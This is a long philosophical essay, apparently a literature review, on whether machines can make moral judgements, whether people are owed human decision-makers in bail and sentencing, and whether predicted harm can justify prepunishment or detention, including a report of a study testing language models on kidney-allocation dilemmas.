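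Danaher makes a similar objection. He points out that a computer could use machine learning to infer moral principles from sample cases without anyone stating them, and mentions that a human brain might be copied in silicon. Purves and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their premises might be false, and replied that if the premises are true, they are true of every future machine. This is correct, but it gives no further reason to believe the premises. Purves and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Language models have made this much harder to believe. They can explain why the carer might have been right to open the door, although no programmer wrote a rule for such cases.

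Purves and colleagues also consider whether a machine without moral judgement might still behave better than a person who has it. Danaher gives the example of a soldier who has good moral judgement but is slow and picks wrong targets 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks wrong targets only 5 per cent of the time. The soldier's mistakes are mostly about the facts. Purves and colleagues accept that the example has some force, and then rely on a separate argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons. A bail program that made fewer mistakes than a judge would raise the same problem. Its lack of moral judgement would be one consideration to weigh against its greater accuracy, and would not by itself settle who should decide.

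### Learning from examples

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a system trained on many people's moral judgements of particular cases. This avoids the need for an explicit moral code, but makes the system dependent on the verdicts in its training data. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports the objection that an average of people's judgements often reflects the majority view or the status quo, either of which may be wrong. Training treats each verdict as the right answer, much as arrests are treated as a record of crime. If staff at the care home had always kept the door shut, a system trained on their decisions would count the carer's act as an error.

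A defender could reply that people also learn morality from the verdicts of those around them, but people sometimes come to reject what they learned. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks holds that moral judgement requires the ability to step back from any goal or principle and ask, "yes, but would it be right?" Someone who could only ask what would maximise happiness, and never whether maximising it was right, would not be making moral judgements in his sense. Neither would a machine that predicted human verdicts perfectly. Sparks adds that such a machine could fix in place the moral opinions of one time and society.

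On his account, the dispute about codes also matters less than it seems, because a machine that used no general principles, as Dancy's view requires, might still be unable to question its own verdicts. Sparks doubts that current methods supply this ability. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, but it cannot assess whether the reward is worth pursuing. He sees no reason to think a machine with this ability is impossible, though he admits nobody knows how to build one.

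### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, distinguishes reckoning from judgement in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment*. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at. A review of the book in *Philosophy Now* gives the example of chess programs that can beat any human player. Judgement, for Smith, is deliberate and dispassionate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action, and that suits the situation. He argued that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to this.

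Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum argue in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* that reckoning can only take values as fixed inputs, whereas judgement includes working out which values matter, which takes imagination and empathy. They contrast countries that let infection rates and hospital capacity dictate their response to COVID-19 with countries that kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic harm. The formula for the bail threshold is reckoning, because someone decided how bad each of the two errors would be before the defendant arrived. The carer used judgement, because she had to realise that the bench mattered before she could give it any weight.

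Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised and offers less guidance than he suggests on when institutions should use AI. In a bail case, for example, a Kentucky judge who decides by telephone in a few minutes has little opportunity to deliberate about the defendant's situation. If such a decision also falls short of judgement, Smith's distinction is as much a criticism of the court as of the computer. It could support giving judges more time, or using a formula for decisions that already involve no real judgement.

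Smith's remark about the AI of his day may also be out of date, since language models can suggest considerations unprompted. It is harder to establish whether a model has ethical commitments. A judge who jails the wrong person may lie awake over it, but a model's apology for the same mistake does not show that anything is at stake for the model.

Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that intelligent machines will raise serious difficulties whether or not they are conscious. If they are not, they may lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. If they are, they may have moral standing of their own, and it could be wrong to create them to do people's bidding.

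Neither side of the dilemma is conclusive. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being can have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. If she is right, a machine without feelings could still make moral judgements. Empathy may help the carer notice the man's grief, but a machine might notice it in some other way. The worry about conscious machines concerns how people would treat them, not whether they would judge well. Employees are conscious too, and institutions already have them make moral decisions, but employees are paid and can resign. Using a conscious machine without comparable rights would be unfair to it, even if it made excellent decisions.

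### Decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people should ask what machines ought to do rather than what they can do. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed when people took it as a step towards automated therapy. He saw no limit to how intelligent computers might become. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (quoted in Berry 2024, *Judging Computation*), he writes that computers can make judicial decisions but "ought not be given such tasks". Even when their decisions are correct, he adds, they reach them on bases that no human being should accept.

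Weizenbaum argues that people should not now give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. That could change, but he means his second reason to be permanent. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) argues that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had seen no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as objects.

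The reply about therapy is a prediction about patients that evidence could show to be wrong. The claim about unacceptable bases is harder to assess, because Weizenbaum does not say clearly what an acceptable basis would be. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a largely admiring review, Angus (1979) complains that Weizenbaum explains the defects of calculation but never says what judgement is. Without such an account, Weizenbaum's claim is difficult to apply to bail, where a judge and a formula may both rely on the same list of missed court dates.

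The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices offers one way to fill the gap. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies it to AI with the example of someone choosing between working as a musician and working as an accountant. Neither job seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would settle the matter, but it doesn't seem to. Chang concludes that the jobs are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. The person has to choose by committing to one kind of life, and Kozlovski argues that someone who leaves this choice to a computer gives up the power to shape who they are. A more accurate computer wouldn't help, because the choice has no correct answer.

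Kozlovski includes public choices, such as whether a society should put the worst-off first or help those who would benefit most. The supervision programme faced this choice when it had to choose between Ann, whose risk was higher, and Ben, whom it would help more. His argument is a good reason for citizens or their representatives to choose the aim, but a weaker reason for a person to decide each case, because a county that had chosen to help those who would benefit most could let a computer find them.

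### What tests of language models show

Researchers can test how language models answer moral questions without first settling what judgement is. The results could show that a model agrees with people, that it is consistent, or that it responds to reasons, meaning that its verdict changes when, and only when, something morally relevant changes. A system could have any of these qualities without the others. For example, a program that always recommended tossing a coin would be consistent but would not respond to reasons.

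Some studies ask people to rate moral advice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites three of them, published between 2023 and 2025, as showing that people perceive language models' advice on real dilemmas as better than that of professional ethicists. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, who have no agreed solution to check it against and may prefer a clear and sympathetic answer to a correct one.

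In a more revealing test, published in August 2026, Hosseini and colleagues asked 12 language models to answer as participants in a study about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. Seven of the models ran both with and without "reasoning", a mode in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers, giving 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the story in ten separate sessions. The human answers came from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

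People and models agreed almost exactly when asked, in a related set of stories, whether Patient B was responsible for the habit. People averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale and models 4.43. But they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6 per cent gave it to Patient A, 3.2 per cent gave it to Patient B and the rest left it to chance. Reasoning models chose Patient A in only 9.4 per cent of their answers and other models in 24.7 per cent, and most configurations nearly always left it to chance. Models also rated deciding by the habit as more unfair than people did, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9.

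This disagreement doesn't show that the models judged badly. Many ethicists also think that doctors should not ration care by blame, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus. A person who voted with the minority in the human study would not lack moral judgement for that reason, so a model that matched the majority would only have shown that it could predict the majority.

The models were fairly consistent. Most preferred to allocate kidneys, lung cancer treatment and hip replacements by chance, and still did when Hosseini and colleagues reworded that option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Their verdicts also matched what they said was fair. But the models were much less willing to call Patient B "at fault" for missing out than "responsible" for it, while people treated the two terms alike. One configuration of Claude Haiku left every kidney decision to chance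 but gave 85 per cent of the hip replacements to Patient A. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, so a hospital's policy could depend on which model it bought.

The study also contains some evidence that the models respond to reasons. Like people, they rated Patient B as less responsible for the disease and for missing out on treatment when the patient had given up the habit. The models also took account of what the patient could have known. Models without reasoning chose Patient A in 37.4 per cent of answers when Patient B had known the risk, and in 12.6 per cent when Patient B had no easy way of finding out. People's answers hardly changed. Unavoidable ignorance is a standard excuse in ethics, so on this point the models tracked a recognised moral reason more closely than people did. Whether the habit was drinking, smoking or drugs made little difference to the models or to people,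 as one would expect if they were attending to the structure of the case.

A model could produce this pattern by imitating what ethics textbooks say about informed choice. Hosseini and colleagues read the models' written reasoning, looking at answers that rated Patient B highly responsible but still left the decision to chance. Most of these answers mentioned Patient B's responsibility, then set it aside in the name of fairness. This makes it less likely that the models overlooked the connection, but a written explanation is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

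Hosseini and colleagues also did part of the judging when they wrote the stories, because they chose which facts to include, made the patients alike in every other way and offered three options. The carer had to notice that grief and the bench mattered, and to think of asking a colleague to cover for her. The study therefore shows that models can respond to some moral reasons when someone has picked them out. It did not test whether models would find those reasons in a messy case, or whether they could come to doubt the principle of equal chances that most of them applied. A better test would give the models long, realistic case files, change one important fact without drawing attention to it, and compare their answers with those of experienced staff who had read the same files.

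Hosseini and colleagues warn that partial agreement could mislead doctors. A doctor who sees a model agree that a patient is responsible for an illness may expect its recommendation to reflect that, but the model will usually recommend an equal chance of treatment. A hospital that let such a model allocate treatment would adopt equal chances as its policy, so its ethics committee should decide whether it wants that policy before anyone installs the model.

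## Is a person owed a decision by another human being?

Suppose a court has a program that decides bail as well as its best judge. The judge jails a man after weighing everything relevant to his case. The program jails a second man whose case is identical, and both decisions are correct. The second man cannot complain that he got a worse decision, and arguing that machines cannot really judge would not help him, because the best judge would have jailed him too. Philosophers have suggested four other complaints. He could object that the program had no reasons for jailing him, that nobody felt the weight of the decision, that it did not come from the community, or that nobody will answer for it if it turns out badly.

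If the judge and the program are equally accurate, even a slight complaint about being judged by a program is enough to favour the judge. If the program is more accurate, the complaint has to be serious enough to justify the extra harm that relying on judges would do.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a code, but their second argument doesn't depend on that claim. They imagine a racist who wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group. When his country fights a just war against an army drawn from that group, he enlists and kills only soldiers he may kill under the laws of war. They think his motive makes his conduct morally worse, although he breaks no rule. Then they imagine a soldier who is a sociopath. He hates nobody, but moral reasons do not move him, and people are still uneasy about sending him to kill.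 An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because moral reasons do not move it either.

The same reasoning applies to the bail program. Anyone who seriously harms a person ought to do so for the reasons that justify the harm. To act for a reason, an agent must in some way regard it as a reason, and Purves and colleagues hold that a machine does not regard anything as a reason. On their view, even a correct decision to jail someone falls short if a machine makes it, because the machine does not act for the reasons that justify the decision.

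They accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection. Unlike an ordinary landmine, one that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without having the right reasons. But it would also spare civilians, and they think this benefit has to be weighed against the objection.

Critics can reply that motives show what kind of person someone is, not whether the act was wrong. The law only partly supports this view. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) notes that American courts can strike down a government decision made for a forbidden reason, such as race, even if officials could lawfully have made the same decision for another reason. But that rule protects people from bad reasons, and a program has no reasons of its own. The county that adopted the program may have had good ones, such as protecting the public and sparing harmless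 people from jail. Those reasons concern bail in general, not this particular man, but a quarantine order that confines every traveller from an infected region also rests on general reasons, and few people think it wrongs each traveller. If this complaint has any force, it probably matters little unless the other considerations are evenly balanced.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that some decisions should be made by a human being even if a machine would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. These are decisions that someone in a role such as judge or doctor owes to a particular defendant or patient. That person deserves what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which is due to anyone simply for being a human moral agent. Susienka argues that a correct answer is not enough to show this respect.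 Someone has to endorse the decision as right for this person, while understanding what it will do to their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. On her account, a machine cannot do it, and neither does an official who only reads out the machine's result.

Asking a person to sign the result does not solve the problem. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have an AI system draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, which would cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the draft, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. A referee who has five minutes and knows that disagreement will prompt an investigation has good reason to sign the draft unchanged. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame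 for decisions they only partly control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Susienka thinks officials also lose occasions to question the law. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one person after another keeps facing the question of whether it is right. If a program applies the law, fewer people face that question, and citizens may come to feel that they are not responsible for their society's laws. This prediction could be wrong, because defence lawyers and journalists would still see what the law did to people.

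The more serious objection is that overworked officials often show no such respect. Huq thinks it can itself be an indignity to go before a powerful stranger who quickly ranks you, discusses your failings in public and may take a dislike to you. He suggests that an impersonal decision could protect a person's dignity better, though he offers no data on how defendants feel. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that people's flaws don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Susienka could add that a rushed judge is failing in a duty, and that the court should give the judge more time. This is a good answer where a court can afford it. But a defendant whose only alternative is a two-minute telephone call gives up very little respect by accepting the program.

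People other than the defendant also have claims. Langford (2020) asks critics of automation to keep in mind the trade-off between human and machine failure. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases, needlessly jail 100 people and release 20 who go on to hurt someone, while a program would needlessly jail 80 and release 15 who hurt someone. A defendant who knew only that he was one of the 1,000 would face a 10 per cent chance of needless jail with the judges and 8 per cent with the program. He might reasonably accept the higher risk in return for a hearing before a person. But the five additional people hurt under the judges would get nothing in return, and the community ought to respect them too.

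Huq reports a real case of this kind from Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, officials went back to choosing the dig sites themselves and found defective pipes far less often. Pipes aren't owed respect, so the families with bad pipes lost out without anyone gaining the respect that Susienka wants to protect.

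She concedes that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, but wants people who choose it to recognise what they are giving up. Her argument therefore shows a real loss, but not how many people a machine would have to save from being wrongly jailed or harmed to outweigh it.

### Condemnation

Susienka's argument is about the person who receives the decision, but a criminal sentence also matters to the victim and to everyone else. *Justice by Algorithm*, a 2023 paper in *Criminal Justice Ethics*, makes this point with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy works out each sentence herself, while Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, which chooses sentences exactly as well as Judy does.

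The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment expresses the community's disapproval, which distinguishes prison from a parking fine. *Justice by Algorithm* extends the idea to sentencing. By choosing a long sentence, Judy tells the offender how wrong the crime was and shows the victim that the community takes their rights seriously. Joe cannot do this, because his sentences do not reflect his own view of the crimes. He can justify his decision to rely on ProTRACTOR, but it would make no sense to ask him why one burglar got two years and another got three.

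One remedy would be for Joe to understand the program's reasons and decide for himself whether to accept them. The paper argues that this is unlikely to work, because a program as good as Judy would probably be complex and judges tend to trust such recommendations too much. It also considers letting the program's designers express condemnation, since they can build it to punish some crimes more severely than others, but a private company's disapproval is not the community's. The paper therefore proposes "meaningful public control", which requires people who act for the political community to be responsible for every sentence. These people could be judges or the staff of a public agency that designs the program. A contractor could write it under strict public instructions, but if the program learned its own rule, people would need some way to see how it worked.

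This remedy gives up much of the case for a human judge. If a public agency can condemn a burglar through a program it designed, the burglar need not meet anyone who has considered his case. A legislature condemns people in much the same way when it fixes a mandatory sentence. Condemnation may have to respond to the details of a crime, but by assumption ProTRACTOR takes account of those details as well as Judy does.

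The argument also does not apply outside punishment. A court that detains a defendant before trial is not condemning him, because the law presumes him innocent, so the man the program jailed on Tuesday cannot use this argument. It does count against basing sentences on risk scores, no matter who uses them. If a judge gives a 20-year-old a longer sentence than a 40-year-old for the same burglary because young people score as riskier, the extra time does not reflect any difference in how wrong the burglaries were.

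### Someone to answer for it

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills civilians it should have spared. The programmers did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong for armies to use these weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

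A bail program could create the same gap. Even one as good as the best judge will sometimes jail a harmless person, who may lose his home as a result. He may want compensation, an explanation, an apology or somebody's punishment, and not all of these require finding a culprit. The county can compensate him because its program caused the loss, or because it benefited from using the program. The county could also promise, before using the program, to pay for every mistake.

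Officials can also deserve blame for adopting a system. They are reckless if they know that a program makes serious mistakes and use it anyway, and negligent if they never check. After the Dutch welfare scandal, ministers resigned over a system that none of them had written. The hardest case is when officials tested the program carefully and it still made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Nobody deserves punishment for that, just as a careful judge doesn't deserve punishment for an honest mistake.

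A judge can explain why she jailed a particular man, and she can be sorry. The officials who adopted a predictive program can apologise for the policy, but they may be unable to say why it picked him. This difference is real but often smaller in practice. A Kentucky judge could justify departing from the program's recommendation with two words over the telephone, and defendants generally cannot sue American judges over their rulings. A program like the PSA, which adds up points that anyone can check, may provide a fuller explanation than those two words.

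The argument about blame is even weaker if the program is also more accurate than the judge. A court that kept a less accurate judge so that victims would have someone to hold responsible would cause more harm. Amends matter because the harm matters, so preventing the harm should come first.

### A right to a human decision

Governments have begun to endorse a right to a human decision, which would meet some of these complaints, although its legal force varies. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the right's supporters. The paper distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions.

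The four complaints support different versions of the right. A right to contest would help a person who wants an explanation or a correction. An opt-out suits Susienka's argument, because she accepts that some people may prefer a machine, for instance if courts have a record of treating people like them unfairly. If sentences must express a judge's condemnation, however, machines would have to be excluded, because the condemnation is also for the victim's sake and the offender should not be able to choose a machine instead.

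Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq rejects the usual grounds for it. He begins with the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq argues that every system makes some mistakes, and that a mistake does not by itself show that the system wronged her. He asks instead whether the system was flawed, in which case the agency should repair it for everyone.

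Huq also fears that human reviewers would add more mistakes than they removed. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula for setting prison terms, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and racial disparities grew as well. He treats this as a warning about adding human discretion to a formula, though a wider spread of sentences does not prove that judges made more mistakes.

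Whether review adds mistakes depends on who asks for it and how good the reviewers are. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them by mistake. Those 50 applicants all appeal because they know something is wrong, and 150 others appeal too.

| Reviewers decide correctly | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Mistakes left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 70% of appeals | 35 | 45 | 60 |
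| 75% of appeals | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90% of appeals | 45 | 15 | 20 |

Reviewers who guess how an applicant will behave may well be right less than 75 per cent of the time. But a reviewer who only has to check whether a criminal record belongs to the woman at the desk will nearly always be right. Huq's worry is therefore a good reason to limit the review of forecasts, but not to deny Taylor a person who can correct her file.

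He finds the other grounds no stronger. Officials make many decisions without giving reasons, and a program already contains its designers' reasons. Nobody has a right to the mercy that a human being might show. He suspects that the remaining demand for a human decision-maker is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

Huq limits his case for machine decisions to frequent decisions for which good records exist, which excludes most court trials but includes bail. He relies on evidence that machines generally make fewer mistakes than people in such decisions. No experiment has shown this for a bail formula deciding alone, so his argument gives courts a reason to build and test better programs but not yet to remove the judge.

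The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, defends a right to a human decision by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mainly wants an accurate diagnosis, and it may hardly matter whether a doctor or a program makes it. Tasioulas argues that sentencing by a robot judge would sacrifice values such as reciprocity among fellow citizens, solidarity and accountability, even if the robot were less biased than a human judge. A human judge, unlike a program, lives under the law she applies and could stand trial under it.

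Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Tasioulas's work, describes the right as human review of a machine's decision, similar to an appeal to a higher authority. This is a modest demand that lets the machine decide first. In his essay, Tasioulas relies largely on the reader's intuition about sentencing, and he admits it is hard to balance human judgement against treating like cases alike. He does not show that reciprocity is worth a given number of additional mistakes.

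His comparison is still useful for decisions about harm, because many of them contain both kinds of question. A psychiatrist deciding whether to detain a patient needs an estimate of the danger, for which accuracy matters most, as it does with a tumour. She also has to decide whether that danger justifies taking away the patient's freedom. Tasioulas criticises Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for treating bail as mainly a forecast and neglecting the seriousness of the charge and the effect of jail on the defendant's family. On his view, a court could let a program make the forecast while a judge remained responsible for deciding whether to detain the defendant.

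### What people say they object to

Earlier research found that people are generally reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested whether they mind less when a machine only enforces rules that someone else has made. In the last of five experiments, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. About half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to enforce them, while the rest read that it needed someone to set the standards. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to show whether a human or an AI system would produce more ethical results, with 100 the strongest preference for AI, and explained their answers.

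| | Enforcing set rules | Deciding what the rules should be |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference for AI | 46.9 | 34.5 |
| Said AI has no selfish motives | 35% | 18% |
| Said moral matters need a human | 33% | 52% |

People objected much less to the AI enforcer, although both averages are below 50, so they still leaned slightly towards the human even for enforcement. In the earlier experiments, separate groups saw either an AI enforcer or a human one, and rated the company better when it used AI. In a test about a bank, for example, the company scored 5.24 with AI and 4.21 with a human on a seven-point scale. Participants suspected the human of having ulterior motives, and the bank in the story paid its executives according to profit.

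This suggests that people might accept a bail program that applies a published threshold more readily than one that chooses its own, especially if they distrust the judge. But the participants were onlookers judging companies, and none of them faced jail. People who trust a machine to check factories may still want a human being to decide whether they get bail.

Attitudes to decisions by AI may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public could eventually demand them, and Huq expects that treatment now seen as dehumanising may seem ordinary to the next generation. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She sees this as a sign of how much trust people have lost in one another, and thinks a society should try to repair that trust before handing its most serious decisions to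 AI.

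## Can foreseen harm justify acting against someone who has done nothing wrong?

An institution that trusts a forecast, whether from a judge or a program, still has to decide what it may do in response. Suppose a predictive system estimates that Daniel, who is 19 and has no convictions, has a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone within a year. The city could offer him a job and counselling. It could send officers to his home or monitor his phone. It could restrict his freedom with a curfew or detention, or punish him for an assault he might commit.

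| Response | What Daniel loses | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help | Nothing, if he can refuse freely | The help does enough good for its cost |
| Watching | Privacy, and perhaps his reputation | Grounds for concern that match the intrusion |
| Restricting | Freedom to move, work and meet people | A serious danger, no milder remedy, and a reason why he should bear the cost |
| Punishing | Freedom and his good name | A wrong for which he deserves it |

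Of 100 people with Daniel's score, 70 would injure nobody. If the city offers all 100 a job, those 70 are no worse off, so the offer can be sensible even if the forecast is poor. This changes if officials hold a refusal against Daniel, because the offer then works as an order.

Watching someone without his agreement intrudes on him, but most people accept some of it on fairly weak evidence. Ferzan (2014) points out in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* that nobody thinks the police need proof beyond a reasonable doubt before they search someone. Watching can also turn into restriction. Under a 2005 British law, the Home Secretary could impose a "control order" on people he had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. An order could allow officials to search a person's property and track him electronically, but it could also dictate where he worked, whom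 he met and when he left home.

### Punishing before the crime

In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New argued that prepunishment, or punishing a person for an offence before they commit it, can be right. In his example, as Lake retells it, Algy intends to break the speed limit tomorrow and will do so. Ben, a police officer, knows this, and knows that Algy will then leave the country before anyone can fine him. So Ben writes the ticket today, Algy pays it, and the next day Algy speeds.

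Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to punish someone for a crime he never commits, but Algy does commit his. New sees no further reason to object to ticketing him beforehand, and if Ben waits, Algy will go unpunished. He thinks objectors attach "improper moral significance to an insignificant temporal fact".

Algy's willingness to pay makes the case look milder than it is, so Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* (2023), changes it. Ben now arrests Algy and jails him for a night against his will, then releases him in time to speed. Ben knows Algy will speed and isn't trying to stop him. Prepunishment differs in this way from preventive detention, which is meant to prevent the crime.

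Retributivists, who think that punishment should give people what they deserve, usually object to punishing someone for a predicted crime because he has not yet done anything to deserve it. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forks Over Knives* that on this view blame comes from past choices, so a person must do something the law forbids, not merely be at risk of doing it, before he loses the right to determine his own future. Many retributivists dislike risk scores in sentencing for the same reason.

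Kaiserman replies that people sometimes deserve things now for what they will do later. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before he sets out. If he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that he never deserved it, which suggests that they were praising the mission and not just the offer. But people also pay a builder before he has earned the money. The early praise may be a similar advance, given on trust, which people can withdraw if the soldier backs out, but nobody can undo a night Ben has spent in jail.

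Other retributive theories fit New's view better. On one that Kaiserman takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, justice requires the good and bad fortune in a person's whole life to match their good and bad conduct, and it does not matter which comes first. In *Retributivism and Prepunishment*, Patrick Tomlin considers whether retributivists who accept prepunishment should prefer it to ordinary punishment.

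Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that respecting Algy as a moral agent means leaving him the opportunity to decide not to speed. New answered that waiting would be an empty gesture if Ben already knew what Algy would choose. Their disagreement depends on Ben having that knowledge, which a risk score doesn't provide. If the city punished Daniel today, it would take away a real opportunity to choose not to cause harm, because 70 of every 100 people with his score would take that opportunity.

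### Does free will matter?

Smilansky later used his argument to conclude, in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishment. Compatibilists think that people can act freely and deserve blame even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything anyone does (determinism). If the past already fixes that Algy will speed, and Ben can work this out, then compatibilists cannot ask Ben to wait in case Algy changes his mind. They also hold Algy fully responsible. Compatibilism would then conflict with ordinary morality much more than its supporters admit.

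Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from foreknowledge, not determinism. In the paper's example, nothing fixes people's choices in advance, but the police own a time machine. Officers travel forward, watch Smith commit a crime, and come back to arrest him. Waiting for Smith to change his mind is as pointless as waiting for Algy to change his, so anyone who believes in free will faces the same problem.

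Lake reaches a similar result. Compatibilists often say that Algy is able to drive slowly in the sense that he would if he chose to. Determinism doesn't remove that ability, so if it is the one that deserves respect, compatibilists can object to prepunishment as Smilansky does. Lake's second defence is that punishment should make sense to the person who receives it, and Algy can't be expected to find it reasonable if the crime is still up to him.

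Bill Wringe, in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, explains the intuition against prepunishment by appealing to the idea that punishment communicates something to the offender. That idea does not depend on whether determinism is true. Kaiserman is unconvinced. He imagines Algy, who is jailed for a night before he speeds, meeting victims of road accidents and coming to see that speeding is wrong, while knowing that one day he will be late and do it anyway. Algy's regret could be sincere even though he has not yet committed the offence.

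*Prepunishment for compatibilists* (Smilansky, 2008) quotes Stephen Kearns's response that prepunishment, or punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed, is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody". The dispute about determinism matters little for courts, since both sides are arguing about people whose future conduct someone knows, and courts don't have that knowledge.

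### Would it deter anyone?

In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Preston Greene (2021) argues that prepunishment is hard to defend even for someone who cares only about results. He imagines a company, MegaTech, whose employees collect their salaries from a vault on Fridays. On Mondays the company fires everyone reliably predicted to steal. An employee alone in the vault on Friday has no reason to fear being fired for stealing, because any firing would already have happened.

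Suppose that 70 of 100 employees would never steal, 25 would steal only if they were sure to get away with it, and 5 would steal whatever the penalty. If the company punishes thieves after the fact, 5 people steal. If it relies only on predictions, it fires 30 people, including 25 whom the threat of punishment would have deterred. A country that replaced trials with predictions would likewise jail many people who now obey the law because they fear punishment.

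Greene suggests making predictions only after a person has taken a substantial step towards the crime. He describes a man who would kill his former wife if he had a gun. If the prediction comes before he decides whether to buy one, the threat of punishment gives him no reason not to, but if it comes afterwards, he can avoid punishment by not buying the gun.

Kaiserman considers a more modest scheme that prepunishes only people whom the police could not punish later. Suppose a would-be murderer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the police could punish him either before or after the crime, 10 per cent that they could do so only before, 40 per cent only after, and 30 per cent never. Under ordinary punishment alone, he thinks his chance of being punished is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Adding prepunishment for the 10 per cent raises this to 0.7. By the time his finger is on the trigger, he knows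 that nobody has prepunished him, so he can rule out that 10 per cent. His chance of being punished is then 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, which is still higher than the 0.6 under ordinary punishment alone.

But the police could achieve the same effect without jailing anyone. They could send a letter to everyone they had identified as a future murderer who could not be punished afterwards, and a man who received no letter would make the same calculation. Kaiserman thinks prepunishment could still discourage people from drifting towards crime, and encourage parents and teachers to keep them away from it.

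He concludes that prepunishment is not wrong in principle, but he sets very strict conditions. The authorities must know beyond reasonable doubt that the crime will happen, must know that they cannot or will not prevent it, and must be unable to punish the offender justly afterwards. No risk score comes close to meeting the first condition, since even tools built to predict violence are typically wrong about most of the people they flag.

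Some existing laws may look like prepunishment. Beebee points out that conspiracy to murder is a crime, and that British law since 2006 has punished any conduct in preparation for an intended act of terrorism. She thinks many people support such laws as a way to prevent murders and do not see them as punishing intentions. *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (Greene, 2022) argues that some punishments for attempted crimes are also equivalent to prepunishment. But these laws apply to people who have formed a plan and begun to act on it, and Daniel has done neither.

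### Quarantine and the presumption of harmlessness

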